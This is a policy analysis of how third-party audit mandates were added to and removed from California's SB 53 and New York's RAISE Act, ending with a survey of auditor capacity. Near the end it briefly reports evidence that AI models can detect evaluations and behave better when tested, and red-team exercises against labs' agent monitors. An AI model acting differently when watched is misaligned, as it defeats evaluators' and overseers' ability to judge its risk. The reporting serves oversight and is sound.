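Commenters on third-party evaluation said that the field was immature, that it lacked standards and a developed science of measurement, and that evaluators struggled to get access to the models and systems they wanted to assess. These problems would also affect a compliance audit that required judging the quality of a developer's tests.

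The California Report on Frontier AI Policy responds to the access problem with its proposed safe harbor, which helps with released models but does little for testing before release. Its suggestion about federal institutions partly addresses the shortage of expertise. It does not answer the objection about standards directly, and says only that its authors hold different views on many of the criticisms they received. Elsewhere it largely concedes the point, describing current evaluation methods as "nascent and ad hoc", saying that there are no common standards for measuring how much AI adds to human capabilities, and leaving open which risk evaluations are trustworthy enough to base regulation on. It also cites new evidence that models can often detect when they are being tested, which could lead evaluators to underestimate the danger.

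The expert group's broader reply is that policy should help produce the missing evidence. If nobody outside the companies can study frontier models, the science of evaluation will develop slowly, and waiting for it to mature could take a long time. The group's study of the early internet describes a similar problem with delay. Engineers and officials left security weaknesses in place when the network was small, and these became much harder to fix later.

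This reply works well for research, where others can correct and learn from an early study that used a poor method. It works less well for a legally required audit, because regulators, customers and courts may rely on the auditor's signed conclusion. Without an agreed method, two competent auditors could examine the same company and disagree about whether its tests were adequate.

Still, immature science also strengthens the case for some outside check. CDT argued that because the field is so new, outsiders cannot assume a developer's internal tests are rigorous, even if the developer acted in good faith, so they need to examine the methods. An audit could start with questions that require little scientific judgment, such as whether a promised test took place, and leave harder questions about the test's quality until better standards exist.

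### How legislators used the report

The July 8, 2025 version of SB 53 closely followed the group's advice on transparency but did not require an audit. A developer that hired an outside assessor would have had to disclose how much access the assessor had before release, whether the assessor was independent, and what limits the developer had placed on the work or on the release of the findings. Bommasani and colleagues wanted nearly the same details made public.

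The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described this version as an attempt to implement the group's recommendations. In the same analysis, it said its own amendments would "implement the Working Group's recommendations to use third-party assessments" by requiring annual audits from 2030. The group had recommended third-party assessment, but the committee added the annual schedule, the legal duty and the focus on a developer's own safety protocol.

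The committee's choice has some basis in the group's wish that developers follow their stated practices. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, explained the bill in similar terms. Companies would define and publish their own safety protocols, "and then they will have to follow them," she said, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). An audit is one way to check whether they do. But the group had also recommended whistleblower protections and incident reporting, and SB 53 already contained both, so legislators could remove the audit requirement and still say, with some justification, that the bill followed the advice of the governor's experts.

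## How an audit requirement entered SB 53 and was removed

SB 53 contained an audit requirement for about six weeks in the summer of 2025. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, but the Assembly's privacy committee proposed the audit requirement, as one of several amendments that he accepted. The Assembly Appropriations Committee then removed the requirement.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Audit clause in the bill |
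|---|---|---|
| May 28 | Senate passes SB 53, 37 to 0 | No |
| July 8 | New text requires safety frameworks and transparency reports | No |
| July 16 | Privacy committee approves the bill with amendments, 10 to 0 | Added, to begin in 2030 |
| August 29 | Appropriations Committee votes to strike the audit | Struck |
| September 2 | Amended text appears | No |
| September 5 | Floor amendments rewrite other parts of the bill | No |
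| September 11 | Privacy committee approves the bill again, 12 to 1 | No |
| September 12 and 13 | Assembly passes the bill, 59 to 7; Senate agrees, 29 to 8 | No |
| September 29 | Governor Newsom signs it | No |

The final floor votes in this table come from FastDemocracy, a bill-tracking service.

### What the 2030 audit would have checked

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed the proposed clause, section 22757.16, in its July analysis. From January 1, 2030, and at least once a year after that, a large developer would have had to retain an independent third-party auditor to report on two matters:

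- whether the developer had substantially complied with its own safety framework, and any substantial failures during the prior year
- any parts of the framework that were not clear enough for the auditor to tell whether the developer had complied

Suppose a developer's framework promised a bioweapons test before every release and "appropriate precautions" after a worrying result. Under SB 53's audit requirement, the auditor could have checked the first promise against dated records but would have had to report the second as too vague to check. SB 1047 had instead made clarity a legal duty of the developer.

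This would have given developers a reason to write precise promises, though not ambitious ones. The committee wanted auditors who could evaluate whether developers were using appropriate methods to reduce catastrophic risk, but its clause did not require this evaluation.

The auditor would have had access to everything the developer produced to comply with the law and to any other materials "reasonably necessary" for the assessment. Those materials probably included internal test records, since an auditor could hardly check the framework without them. Like SB 1047, the clause did not mention staff interviews or direct access to the model. The auditor would have had to employ or contract at least one expert in corporate compliance and at least one in the technical safety of foundation models. The clause did not define independence or specify an audit method.

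The developer would have had to keep the full report for five years. Within 30 days of finishing, the auditor would have had to send the attorney general a high-level summary that would "fairly present, in all material respects," the outcome. Accountants use a similar phrase when they sign off on a company's financial statements. The clause would also have barred the auditor from knowingly misstating or omitting a material fact in the summary or the report. The attorney general could have sought up to $10,000 from an auditor for each violation.

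The amendments exempted the summaries from California's public records law, though the attorney general could have shared them with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. The public would have seen only an annual report containing anonymized and aggregated information. For example, the report might have shown that two audits had found substantial noncompliance, but not which companies were responsible.

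| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First audits | 2026 | 2030 |
| What the auditor checks | All the duties in the bill's main section, including reasonable care | The developer's own framework: compliance and clarity |
| Audit method | Best practices and binding state rules | Not specified |
| What the attorney general gets | A redacted report, and the full one on request | A high-level summary |
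| What the public gets | A redacted report | Anonymized, aggregated information |
| Maximum fine for an auditor | $50,000, then $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Fine for skipping the audit | Usually none unless the breach caused harm or an imminent threat | Up to $100,000 if the developer knew and nobody was at risk |

The SB 53 audit would have been much easier to carry out than SB 1047's because auditors would not have had to make that bill's hardest judgment, whether a company's safeguards amounted to reasonable care. SB 53 would also have let the state fine a developer for skipping an audit even if no one had been hurt. But the $100,000 fine would have been only 0.1 percent of annual revenue for a developer that just met the amended bill's $100 million threshold. Without a public report, the audit could not have created public pressure on a company to improve, so its effect would have depended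 almost entirely on what the attorney general did with the summaries.

### The committee's reasons for the mandate and the delay

The privacy committee mainly argued that companies should not be the only judges of their own conduct. It compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. It also relied on the governor's expert group.

The committee overstated one of the expert group's examples. The group had written that third-party assessment of energy companies could have helped policymakers make more thoughtful decisions. The committee wrote that the group had said independent audits "could have altered the trajectory of the climate crisis", and concluded from this that a state should not wait for an AI catastrophe before requiring audits.

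The committee also cited New York as a precedent, calling audits arguably the most significant difference between SB 53 and the RAISE Act. This was a mistake, because the RAISE Act no longer had an audit clause. The committee's footnote links to an earlier version of the bill. When the committee compared the two bills again in September, it left out audits.

The bill delayed audits until 2030 because of a shortage of auditors. The committee cited public comments on the expert group's draft and noted that the same concern had come up over three other California bills on AI auditing (AB 1018, AB 1405 and SB 420). It responded that government should help create markets that serve the public when economic forces do not, and that a "four-year runway" would give auditors time to prepare.

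The amendments did little to help an auditing profession develop during those four years. They did not require a state agency to write audit standards, approve auditors, or report in 2029 on whether there were enough of them. If the profession had failed to develop, the audit duty would still have begun on schedule unless the legislature changed the law. Tying the start date to a finding that qualified auditors were available would have addressed the shortage more directly.

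### What changed on August 29 and on September 5

The bill went next to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which examines what legislation would cost the state. In its August 20 analysis, the committee reported that the Department of Justice, which the attorney general heads, expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first fiscal year and $2 million a year after that. The money would pay for eight staff positions and outside consultants to handle incident reports, investigations, publications and enforcement.

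The committee gave no separate figure for the audits. Developers would have paid for them, and from 2030 the state's extra work would mostly have been reading a few summaries a year and adding them to a report that the attorney general already had to write. After the deletion, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave the same Justice Department estimates in a floor analysis of the September 2 text. The estimates give no evidence that dropping the audit saved the state money, though staff may not have updated them.

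The committee made the decision at a "suspense" hearing, where it rules on many bills with significant state costs in one sitting. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2025), the chair, Buffy Wicks, opened with remarks about the state's tight budget and then read out the results for 261 bills. She covered SB 53 in one sentence and gave no reason for the change, and no member discussed it. The bill advanced with Republicans not voting.

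The Assembly Appropriations Committee struck the audit requirement from SB 53 that day and raised the revenue threshold for covered developers from $100 million to $500 million, according to its *Preliminary Results* (2025).

The same list labels the changes to four of Wiener's other bills "author's amendments", but not the changes to SB 53. This suggests that removing the audit requirement was not Wiener's idea, although it does not show who asked for the removal. The list also shows that the committee approved another AI bill with an audit requirement on the same day without changing it, so the committee had no general objection to AI audits. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *SB 503* (2025) describes that bill as calling for independent auditors to check whether developers and users of certain health care AI systems had met their duties to reduce bias.

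The September 5 amendments were much broader, but the audit requirement had already been removed. They moved incident reports from the attorney general to the state Office of Emergency Services, and replaced the attorney general's power to redefine "large developer" with annual advice to the legislature from the Department of Technology. They also renamed the safety framework and required smaller frontier developers to make a few basic disclosures. Companies would now send the state confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, instead of publishing these assessments as the earlier text had required.

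The September 5 amendments probably also shortened the third-party disclosure rules to the version that became law, since the privacy committee lists simpler disclosures alongside the renaming of the framework. The amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The July text had barred developers from using contracts to stop outside safety assessors from reporting dangers or violations to the attorney general. The committee noted that the change left red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) and auditors without protection under the bill's whistleblower rules.

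### The reasons on record

Only one official document gives a reason for the deletion. For its September 11 hearing, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that amendments had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". It then listed 13 changes from both rounds of amendments, starting with the removal of the audit requirement. It did not say which opponents had objected to the audit, or why.

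The opponents' published arguments do not fill that gap. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies in the technology industry sent a letter dated July 12, four days before the committee added the audit, so they could not have been responding to it. The extract of their September letter that the committee printed does not mention audits. In it, they thank Wiener for recent improvements and raise other complaints, including the $1 million maximum penalty.

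In its July letter, the coalition wrote that a developer should not be "beholden" to a safety measure in its published framework if a better one becomes available. An opponent of the audit could have used this argument, because an auditor comparing the company's conduct with its framework might have reported a switch to the better measure as a failure to comply. However, removing the audit does not solve this problem, because the enacted law still penalizes a large developer that fails to follow its own framework.

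The July letter also shows how much the coalition got in other areas. It asked lawmakers to:

- limit the attorney general's power to redefine who the law covers
- merge overlapping definitions
- remove contractors from the whistleblower rules
- let existing documents, such as the "model cards" that companies publish with new models, serve as transparency reports

The final bill did all of these things, at least in part. The coalition had also wanted companies to publish only a short overview of their evaluations and of any role outside assessors played in them. The enacted law requires companies to disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, which is very close to that request.

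This pattern makes "opposition concerns" a believable explanation for the amendments as a whole, but a less convincing one for the August 29 changes. The coalition had argued against defining the law's scope by developer size, and it complained again in September about the $500 million threshold. Whoever asked for the higher threshold probably had different priorities from the coalition, and so may whoever asked to remove the audit requirement.

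Wiener did not explain the deletion at the September 11 hearing. In the transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), he described the recent amendments in some detail, including the revenue threshold, but did not mention the audit requirement. He told members that he had "worked intensively with stakeholders including the administration" after the July hearing. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee that had added the clause, did not mention it either, and no member asked about it.

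Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told the committee that the "most recent final round of amendments" came from negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders. This is the best evidence that Newsom's staff helped shape the bill, but that round was on September 5, a week after the Appropriations vote. Wiener said his talks with the governor's staff followed the July hearing, so the staff may well have discussed the audit earlier, though neither he nor Billen said so. Newsom's veto message on SB 1047 had not objected to audits.

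The sponsors had not made audits a priority either. In a letter that the privacy committee printed in July, the Secure AI Project and its allies said that SB 53 carried out four key recommendations of the expert group: disclosure of how companies manage risk, disclosure of tests before release, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The list did not include third-party assessment. The sponsors kept supporting the bill after the audit requirement was removed, so Wiener lost none of his main allies.

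It also gained him little visible support from the opponents. The Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association still opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it further. The number of groups registered as fully opposed rose from two in July to five in September, though the committee warned that some might not have had time to update their positions.

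Anthropic was not a registered supporter of SB 53 in July but had become one by September. In a letter that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted in a floor analysis, Anthropic praised the bill for using disclosure requirements instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. The letter does not establish that Anthropic wanted the audit removed. An audit of whether a developer follows its own plan is not a technical mandate, and too many parts of the bill had changed to attribute Anthropic's support to any one change.

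The privacy committee's staff seem to have thought the amendments weakened the bill. In July they called it a "holistic transparency framework" that would give insight into the whole process of building a model. In September they dropped "holistic" and wrote that it would give "some insight". They also pointed out that the audit requirement had matched the expert group's emphasis on independent evaluation.

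### Why remove a duty that was four years away?

Nobody involved has explained on the record why the audit requirement was removed from SB 53, so any explanation has to be inferred from the clause and the politics around it. A shortage of auditors does not explain the removal by itself, because the committee had chosen a 2030 start date to address that shortage, and no opponent is on record as saying that four years was too short.

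One likely explanation is that the audit clause, though years from its start date, would have taken effect unless a later legislature repealed or postponed it. Once it was removed, supporters of audits would have to pass a new bill and persuade a governor to sign it. A company that expected to oppose audits in 2029 therefore had good reason to oppose them in 2025, when it only had to get one section removed from a bill that many people wanted to pass.

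The audit requirement would also have affected companies before 2030, because the first report would have covered failures "during the prior year", so conduct in 2029 could have counted. A company would have needed suitable records by then. Its lawyers might have started editing its framework years earlier, knowing that an outsider would eventually compare each promise with what the company had done.

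Other states could also have copied the audit requirement. Wiener told the September hearing that passing SB 53 would send "a very, very loud signal around the country". So companies that operate nationally had reason to care about the requirement even if California's own deadline was far off.

The delay made the audit easier for the bill's supporters to give up. The audit would have produced no safety benefit for four years, and they could try again before 2030, while the disclosure and whistleblower rules would start to work almost immediately. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's previous bill, and a senator negotiating with the governor's staff might reasonably have traded a future audit for a better chance of a signature. This is probably the most convincing explanation, but it rests on the incentives of the people involved, not on their statements.

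### What the enacted law requires instead

Newsom signed *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on September 29. The law requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue of more than $500 million, to describe in their frameworks their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. When they release a new frontier model or substantially modify an existing one, they must also publish a summary of how far third-party evaluators were involved in their risk assessments.

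The July 8 text, which had no audit clause, would have told the public much more about outside testing.

| Information about outside assessment | July 8 text | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| How the developer approaches the use of third parties | Yes | Yes |
| Whether third parties helped assess a particular model | Yes | Yes |
| Results of their assessments | Yes | Only within a summary of assessments under the framework |
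| How much access they had before release, and for how long | Yes | No |
| Whether they were independent | Yes | No |
| Limits on their work or on what they could disclose | Yes | No |
| How far outsiders could reproduce the developer's assessments | Yes | No |

The enacted disclosure requirement can still help journalists or customers compare companies, because a company that releases a model without any outside testing has to make that fairly plain. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, except for statements made reasonably and in good faith. A company that promises in its framework to use outside testers and then does not breaks the law and could face a penalty of up to $1 million.

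But the disclosure shows little about the quality of the testing. One developer could give a university laboratory six weeks with an unreleased model and let it publish whatever it finds, while another could pay a contractor to test its model for two days and forbid the contractor to discuss the results. Both could truthfully report that third-party evaluators took part in assessing biological risks, whereas the July 8 text would have exposed the difference between the two arrangements.

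The disclosure also doesn't show whether a company followed the rest of its framework. An outside tester might find that a model gives dangerous help with bioweapons but not know that the company had promised to delay the release in that case, or that an executive had overruled the promise. Under the removed requirement, auditors starting in 2030 would have had the internal records needed to find out.

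The enacted law kept the duty that the auditor would have checked, which is that large developers must comply with their frameworks. The attorney general can sue those that do not. To discover violations, however, the state has to rely mainly on the companies' own publications and reports, complaints from the public, and employees who come forward. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report that their company has broken the law's disclosure rules.

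The final text may also have made violations harder to prove. The July 8 version required developers to describe their safety measures "in specific detail", while the enacted law requires them to describe how they "approach" each topic. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies welcomed this change. A developer can now more easily write a framework too general to enforce, and the law does not require anyone outside the company to flag the problem.

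## How the audit requirement was removed from New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislators removed the audit requirement from the RAISE Act in early June 2025, more than two months before California's Appropriations Committee struck the one in SB 53. New York's requirement had been in the bill from the start, and companies would have had to comply within months of the governor's signature, whereas California's was added midway through the session and would not have taken effect until 2030.

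Assembly Member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act as A6453 in the Assembly and S6953 in the Senate. Each time legislators amend a New York bill, the state reprints it with a new letter after the number. Print A of both bills included an audit requirement, which legislators removed in print B.

| Version | Date | Annual audit | Whistleblower section | Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Maximum fine (first violation, later ones) |
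|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As introduced | March 5, 2025 (Assembly) | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5%, 15% of spending on computing power |
| Print A | May 16 (Assembly), June 3 (Senate) | Yes | Yes | Yes | $10 million, $30 million |
| Print B | June 9 (both houses) | No | No | Yes | $10 million, $30 million |
| Chapter amendment | Signed March 2026 | No | No | No | $1 million, $3 million |

### The audit requirement as introduced

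The New York State Senate's copy of A6453 as introduced required large developers to hire an auditor each year, starting on the day the Act took effect or 90 days after a company first qualified as a large developer, whichever was later. The Act was to take effect 90 days after becoming law. If the governor had signed this text on December 19, 2025, when she signed the final version, the largest companies would have had to start hiring auditors in March 2026.

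The clause follows SB 1047 closely, often word for word. It gives the auditor the same access to unredacted materials and requires the same four-part signed report. The developer must also keep the full report, publish a redacted copy and give the attorney general access, on nearly the same terms as in SB 1047.

New York's drafters left out the parts of SB 1047 that dealt with the auditors themselves. No state agency was to write audit rules, so "best practices" was the only standard the auditor had to meet. Later rules would have defined independence in California, but not in New York. The bill also had no penalties for auditors. It prohibited developers from knowingly making false statements in the required documents, but the ban did not cover the auditor who signed the report.

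The original bill may have given auditors some whistleblower protection, because its whistleblower section covered contractors who assessed the risk of critical harm "on behalf of the large developer". But a developer could have argued that an independent auditor does not work on its behalf.

New York would have been stricter than California with a developer that never hired an auditor. The attorney general could have sued over any violation of the bill's main section without showing that anyone had been harmed. The maximum fine for a first violation was 5 percent of the developer's total spending on computing power for its frontier models, so the maximum would have been at least $5 million for any company the bill covered.

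The bill based the fine on a spending figure that the developer was supposed to report at the same time as its annual audit report. A company that skipped the audit might not have reported that figure either, leaving the court with no amount from which to calculate the 5 percent.

Print A of the Senate bill, S6953-A, fixed this problem by setting the limits at $10 million and $30 million. It otherwise changed little in the audit clause. Developers would have sent the redacted report to the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services instead of the attorney general. Either office could have asked for a fuller copy, with only the redactions that federal law required.

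### The removal between June 3 and June 9

The audit requirement was removed from the Senate bill between print A and print B, which PolicyRisk's tracking page, *New York S 6953* (2025), dates to June 3 and June 9. The Assembly issued its print A on May 16 and its print B on June 9, according to Open States' *A 6453* (2025). The Senate's June 3 text may have copied the Assembly's May changes, so it does not prove that the sponsors still wanted audits in June.

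The audit requirement in section 1421 of print A is absent from print B, published by the New York State Legislature. In print A, paragraph 3 requires the developer to review its safety framework every year, paragraph 4 requires it to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit", and paragraph 5 covers the reporting of safety incidents. In print B, paragraph 3 is still the developer's own annual review, but paragraph 4 is the duty to report incidents. The word "audit" does not appear in print B.

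Both houses passed print B on June 12, three days after it appeared. The bill's printed history records only that the Senate's Internet and Technology Committee was discharged and that the bill was amended and sent back to the committee. The history doesn't mention the audit or give a reason for any of the changes.

The audit was one of several provisions that legislators cut in print B. They also removed:

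- the whistleblower section
- the rule that a safety framework be specific enough for a third party to check
- the duty of a company about to become a large developer to write a framework before training its model
- the instruction to courts to look past corporate structures that a company had set up to avoid liability

They also narrowed the definition of critical harm and stated that private individuals could not sue under the Act. But they kept the maximum fines and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

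Print B keeps some wording from earlier versions that has lost most of its purpose. It requires a framework to "enable the large developer or third party to comply" with the Act, although the Act no longer gives third parties any duties. It also requires developers to keep test records detailed enough for third parties to replicate the tests, but gives no third party the right to see those records.

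Suppose a developer promised in its framework to test a fine-tuned copy of its model for bioweapons assistance, but tested only the original. Under print A, an auditor could have asked for the record of the promised test, found none, and said so in a report that the public could have read in redacted form. Under print B, the attorney general could read the promise by requesting the framework, but would need a lawsuit, a leak or an admission to learn that the company had broken it.

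*AI Audits*, a legal memo comparing state audit bills, says print B creates "real visibility" through replicable test logs, published frameworks and fast incident reports. This seems to overstate the visibility gained from the logs, which developers had to keep but not publish. The memo argues more persuasively that the change would leave the state relying mainly on the developer's own documentation until something went wrong.

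### Accounts that describe the wrong version

Several accounts from the summer of 2025 describe the bill that passed as if it still required audits. The most consequential was probably a July 16 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which cited New York as a precedent for audits in SB 53.

The committee described a bill that had "recently passed both houses", but its footnote links to print A of the Assembly bill. Other details in the analysis confirm that staff were working from print A. They gave the maximum fines as $10 million and $30 million, whereas the original text used percentages. They also mentioned a $10,000 penalty for violating the whistleblower provisions, which print B did not contain.

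The September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection no longer mentioned audits in New York, but it still linked to print A and still credited the RAISE Act with whistleblower protections that legislators had removed three months earlier. The committee may therefore not have noticed its mistake. SB 53 had lost its own audit requirement by then, so staff may have cut the comparison because it no longer served a purpose.

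Trade and legal publications made similar statements. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* reported that the bill was going to the governor and listed third-party audits among its requirements. Mondaq's June 2025 legal note, *New York Advances Frontier AI Bill*, advised companies to identify qualified auditors and set up systems for keeping audit-ready records. That advice was sensible until June 9, but a company that followed it after the vote would have been preparing for a requirement that legislators had already deleted.

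These mistakes are understandable, because the audit requirement had been in the bill for three months before legislators removed it three days before the vote. Anyone who had summarized the bill in May had little reason to expect that one of its main provisions would be gone by mid-June. But the mistakes made it look as if a second state legislature had endorsed audits, when New York's had just passed the bill without them.

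### The reasons reported in June 2025

MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, published *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) the week after the vote. The article lists four key requirements in the original bill: to have a safety plan, to have a third party review it, to disclose major security incidents, and not to fire employees who flag risks. Recent amendments had removed the third-party review and the protection for employees. MultiState says the audit requirement had "raised concerns regarding costs and effectiveness for model developers."

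This is thin evidence. MultiState does not name anyone who held these concerns, so they could have come from AI companies, other legislators or the sponsors. "Effectiveness" is also ambiguous. The concern could have been that audits might not make models safer, or that they would get in the way of developers' work.

MultiState quotes one of the sponsors, but only on the whistleblower section. Bores's office believed that New York's labor law already covered "most (if not all)" of the conduct that section addressed. That argument doesn't apply to the audit, because the labor law would not require a developer to hire an outsider to check its safety practices. The article does not mention Gounardes or any opponent of the bill.

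The concern about cost has some basis in the bill's text, which would have required developers to pay for an audit every year. But the bill applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, so the expense alone would hardly have threatened their survival. Legislators who thought it excessive could have required an audit every two years or limited its scope to the developer's own framework.

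The doubt about effectiveness is easier to defend if it meant doubt that audits would work. New York was asking for audits within months, although the field had no settled methods and the state had no plan to develop any. The clause set no qualifications for auditors, yet it would have required them to assess compliance with the whole section, including the ban on unreasonably risky releases. A critic could reasonably have expected the first reports to be vague or inconsistent.

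Still, most of these were drafting problems, and SB 1047 had offered a way to fix some of them by assigning the audit rules to a state agency. California's privacy committee found another a month later by limiting the audit to the developer's framework and allowing more than four years to prepare.

*AI Audits* describes a third possibility. Developers would normally face only transparency requirements, but a regulator could order an outside evaluation after certain events, such as a safety incident, a major increase in a model's capabilities, or evidence that outsiders could not replicate the developer's test records. This would have lowered costs and required fewer auditors. But outsiders would usually have arrived after a warning sign, whereas an annual audit might find a skipped test before it mattered.

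New York may have chosen none of these alternatives partly because the legislature was about to adjourn. Deleting a clause is much quicker than negotiating qualifications, standards and a start date. *AI Audits* suggests that legislators in both states removed audits to make their bills easier to pass. This fits the timing and the other changes in print B, nearly all of which favored developers. But the memo cites no statement from any legislator, so its explanation is an inference.

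### Why the governor's negotiations cannot explain the loss

The RAISE Act's audit requirement was removed before Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes to the bill with the legislature, although those talks changed the bill far more than the June amendments did. Print B appeared without an audit clause on June 9, and the legislature did not send her the bill until December 9, according to Open States' *S 6953* (2025).

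According to MultiState, a long time can pass before the governor acts on a bill because New York's legislature, by long-standing practice, holds it until she asks for it. She can use that time to negotiate chapter amendments. No law requires the legislature to pass the agreed changes once she has signed, but MultiState knows of no case in which it refused. Hochul had changed roughly one in seven of the bills sent to her, more than any of her predecessors.

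A9449, the chapter amendment that made the agreed changes, repeals the article "as proposed in legislative bills numbers S. 6953-B and A. 6453-B" and replaces it with a new one, according to the New York State Senate's text. Those B prints already lacked an audit requirement, so the chapter amendment did not remove it.

Hochul could still have influenced the bill indirectly in June. Her staff may have told legislators what she would accept, or the sponsors may have trimmed the bill because they feared a veto like Newsom's of SB 1047. MultiState mentions that veto as a precedent but reports no contact with the governor's office before the vote.

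She could also have asked for the audit requirement to be restored, but if she did, the final text shows no sign that she succeeded. The requirement probably would not have lasted even if it had still been in the bill in December. The chapter amendment replaced most of the Act with language from SB 53, which by then had no audit clause, and even removed the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, which legislators had kept in June.

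### What the amended Act requires of outside evaluators

The chapter amendment, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, contains the same two provisions on outside assessment as SB 53. A large frontier developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties and, when it releases a model, summarize "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved."

Print B had no equivalent of either provision, so on this one point Hochul's negotiations gave the public slightly more information than the legislature had voted for in June. But they also removed the duty to keep test records that third parties could use to replicate the tests. Those records would have been valuable if a later legislature had brought audits back.

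The two states require nearly identical frameworks and transparency reports. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, says they are identical, but California asks developers to describe how they "approach" each topic, while New York asks them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" it. A New York regulator could use that wording to object to a vague framework, and a more detailed framework would be easier for an auditor to check if the state ever required an audit.

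Other differences matter more for enforcement. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that California's law protects whistleblowers, while New York's instead requires developers to file a disclosure statement about the company. New York also requires incident reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and lets its regulator write binding rules. New York will therefore learn of incidents sooner, but the Act itself does less to help employees report a company that ignores its own framework.

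The regulator is a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, whose costs large frontier developers must pay. It may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would serve safety and transparency. It could probably use this power to make developers disclose how long outside evaluators had access to a model, who paid them, and whether they were free to publish. California's legislators dropped these details from SB 53. Whether the office could require an annual audit is much less clear, because requiring developers to hire an outside firm goes well beyond reporting. The Act also gives the office no express power to inspect a developer's internal records.

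Josephine Schwab, a research associate with the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, points out in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* that a developer can satisfy the law with either rigorous evaluators or consultants who tick boxes. She also argues that punishing companies for breaking their own frameworks rewards those that promise little. A simple compliance audit would not solve that problem and might make it worse.

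For that reason, Schwab wants assessors not only to check compliance but also to repeat the developer's capability tests, try to break its safeguards, and judge whether the framework is adequate to the risks. The clause that New York removed would have required auditors to check compliance. It would also have partly covered the framework's adequacy, because auditors had to report on whether the developer had put appropriate safeguards in place. It did not require them to repeat tests or try to break safeguards.

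Schwab concedes that nobody has an authoritative standard for judging whether a framework is adequate. She argues that the legal duty should come first and the standards afterward, through rulemaking. People who doubted the effectiveness of audits in 2025 would probably have preferred the standards to come first. New York has tried neither approach. The original bill required audits but did not assign any agency to write standards for them. The amended Act dropped the audit requirement and created an office that can write rules. A 2026 New York bill would add third-party verification.

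## Whether there are enough qualified and independent auditors

California's privacy committee delayed SB 53's audits until 2030 because of a shortage of auditors, and opponents of audit mandates still make that argument. In a letter against AB 1405, a California bill to register AI auditors, the state's Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), they also complained of missing audit procedures and rules of conduct for auditors, and of too few resources for complex audits. NetChoice, another trade association, told legislators in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) that developers would have to hire "non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits against non-existent standards".

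The argument combines possible shortages of people, technical skill, access to the companies and agreed methods. Hiring and training can make up for a lack of people, but they cannot supply agreed methods or make a company open its files.

### Who could audit a frontier developer

The accounting profession is the largest potential source of auditors. In *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*, Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that supported the Illinois bill, said AI companies were widely expected to be able to use the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). He also mentioned members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of smaller research groups.

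Accountants already test internal controls and compare clients' records with their public statements, which is much of what a compliance audit involves. The Big Four accounting firms employ far more people than all the AI evaluation groups combined, but they do not specialize in frontier AI safety. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that the dedicated capacity for safety evaluation was concentrated in a handful of specialized nonprofits and government-backed institutes, and estimated that these groups employed only a few hundred people working on frontier AI. Several of its authors work for organizations that would benefit from more demand for audits, so they had little reason to exaggerate the shortage.

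METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, has done some of the work closest to auditing. On its website, METR names 25 technical and 7 operations staff. In August 2026, METR reported that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Its published work includes:

- five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, from October 2025 to November 2026
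- two three-week exercises, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, to find weaknesses in the systems that monitor the companies' own AI agents
- an assessment of the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026)

For one of the five reviews, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but found the report's reasoning weak in several places. METR worried that the model might have behaved better because it detected that it was being tested, and found minor misbehavior that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR also said its confidence rested partly on the model having been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

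An outside reviewer can therefore read a developer's confidential material and criticize it in public. But METR was judging an argument about risk, whereas a compliance auditor would check whether Anthropic had done what it promised. In May, METR (2026) published another review, of Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR released an original and an updated version of this review because it expected Anthropic to revise its report.

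METR had much less access in its early years. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it asked people not to say it had "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, because it had worked under nondisclosure agreements and lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

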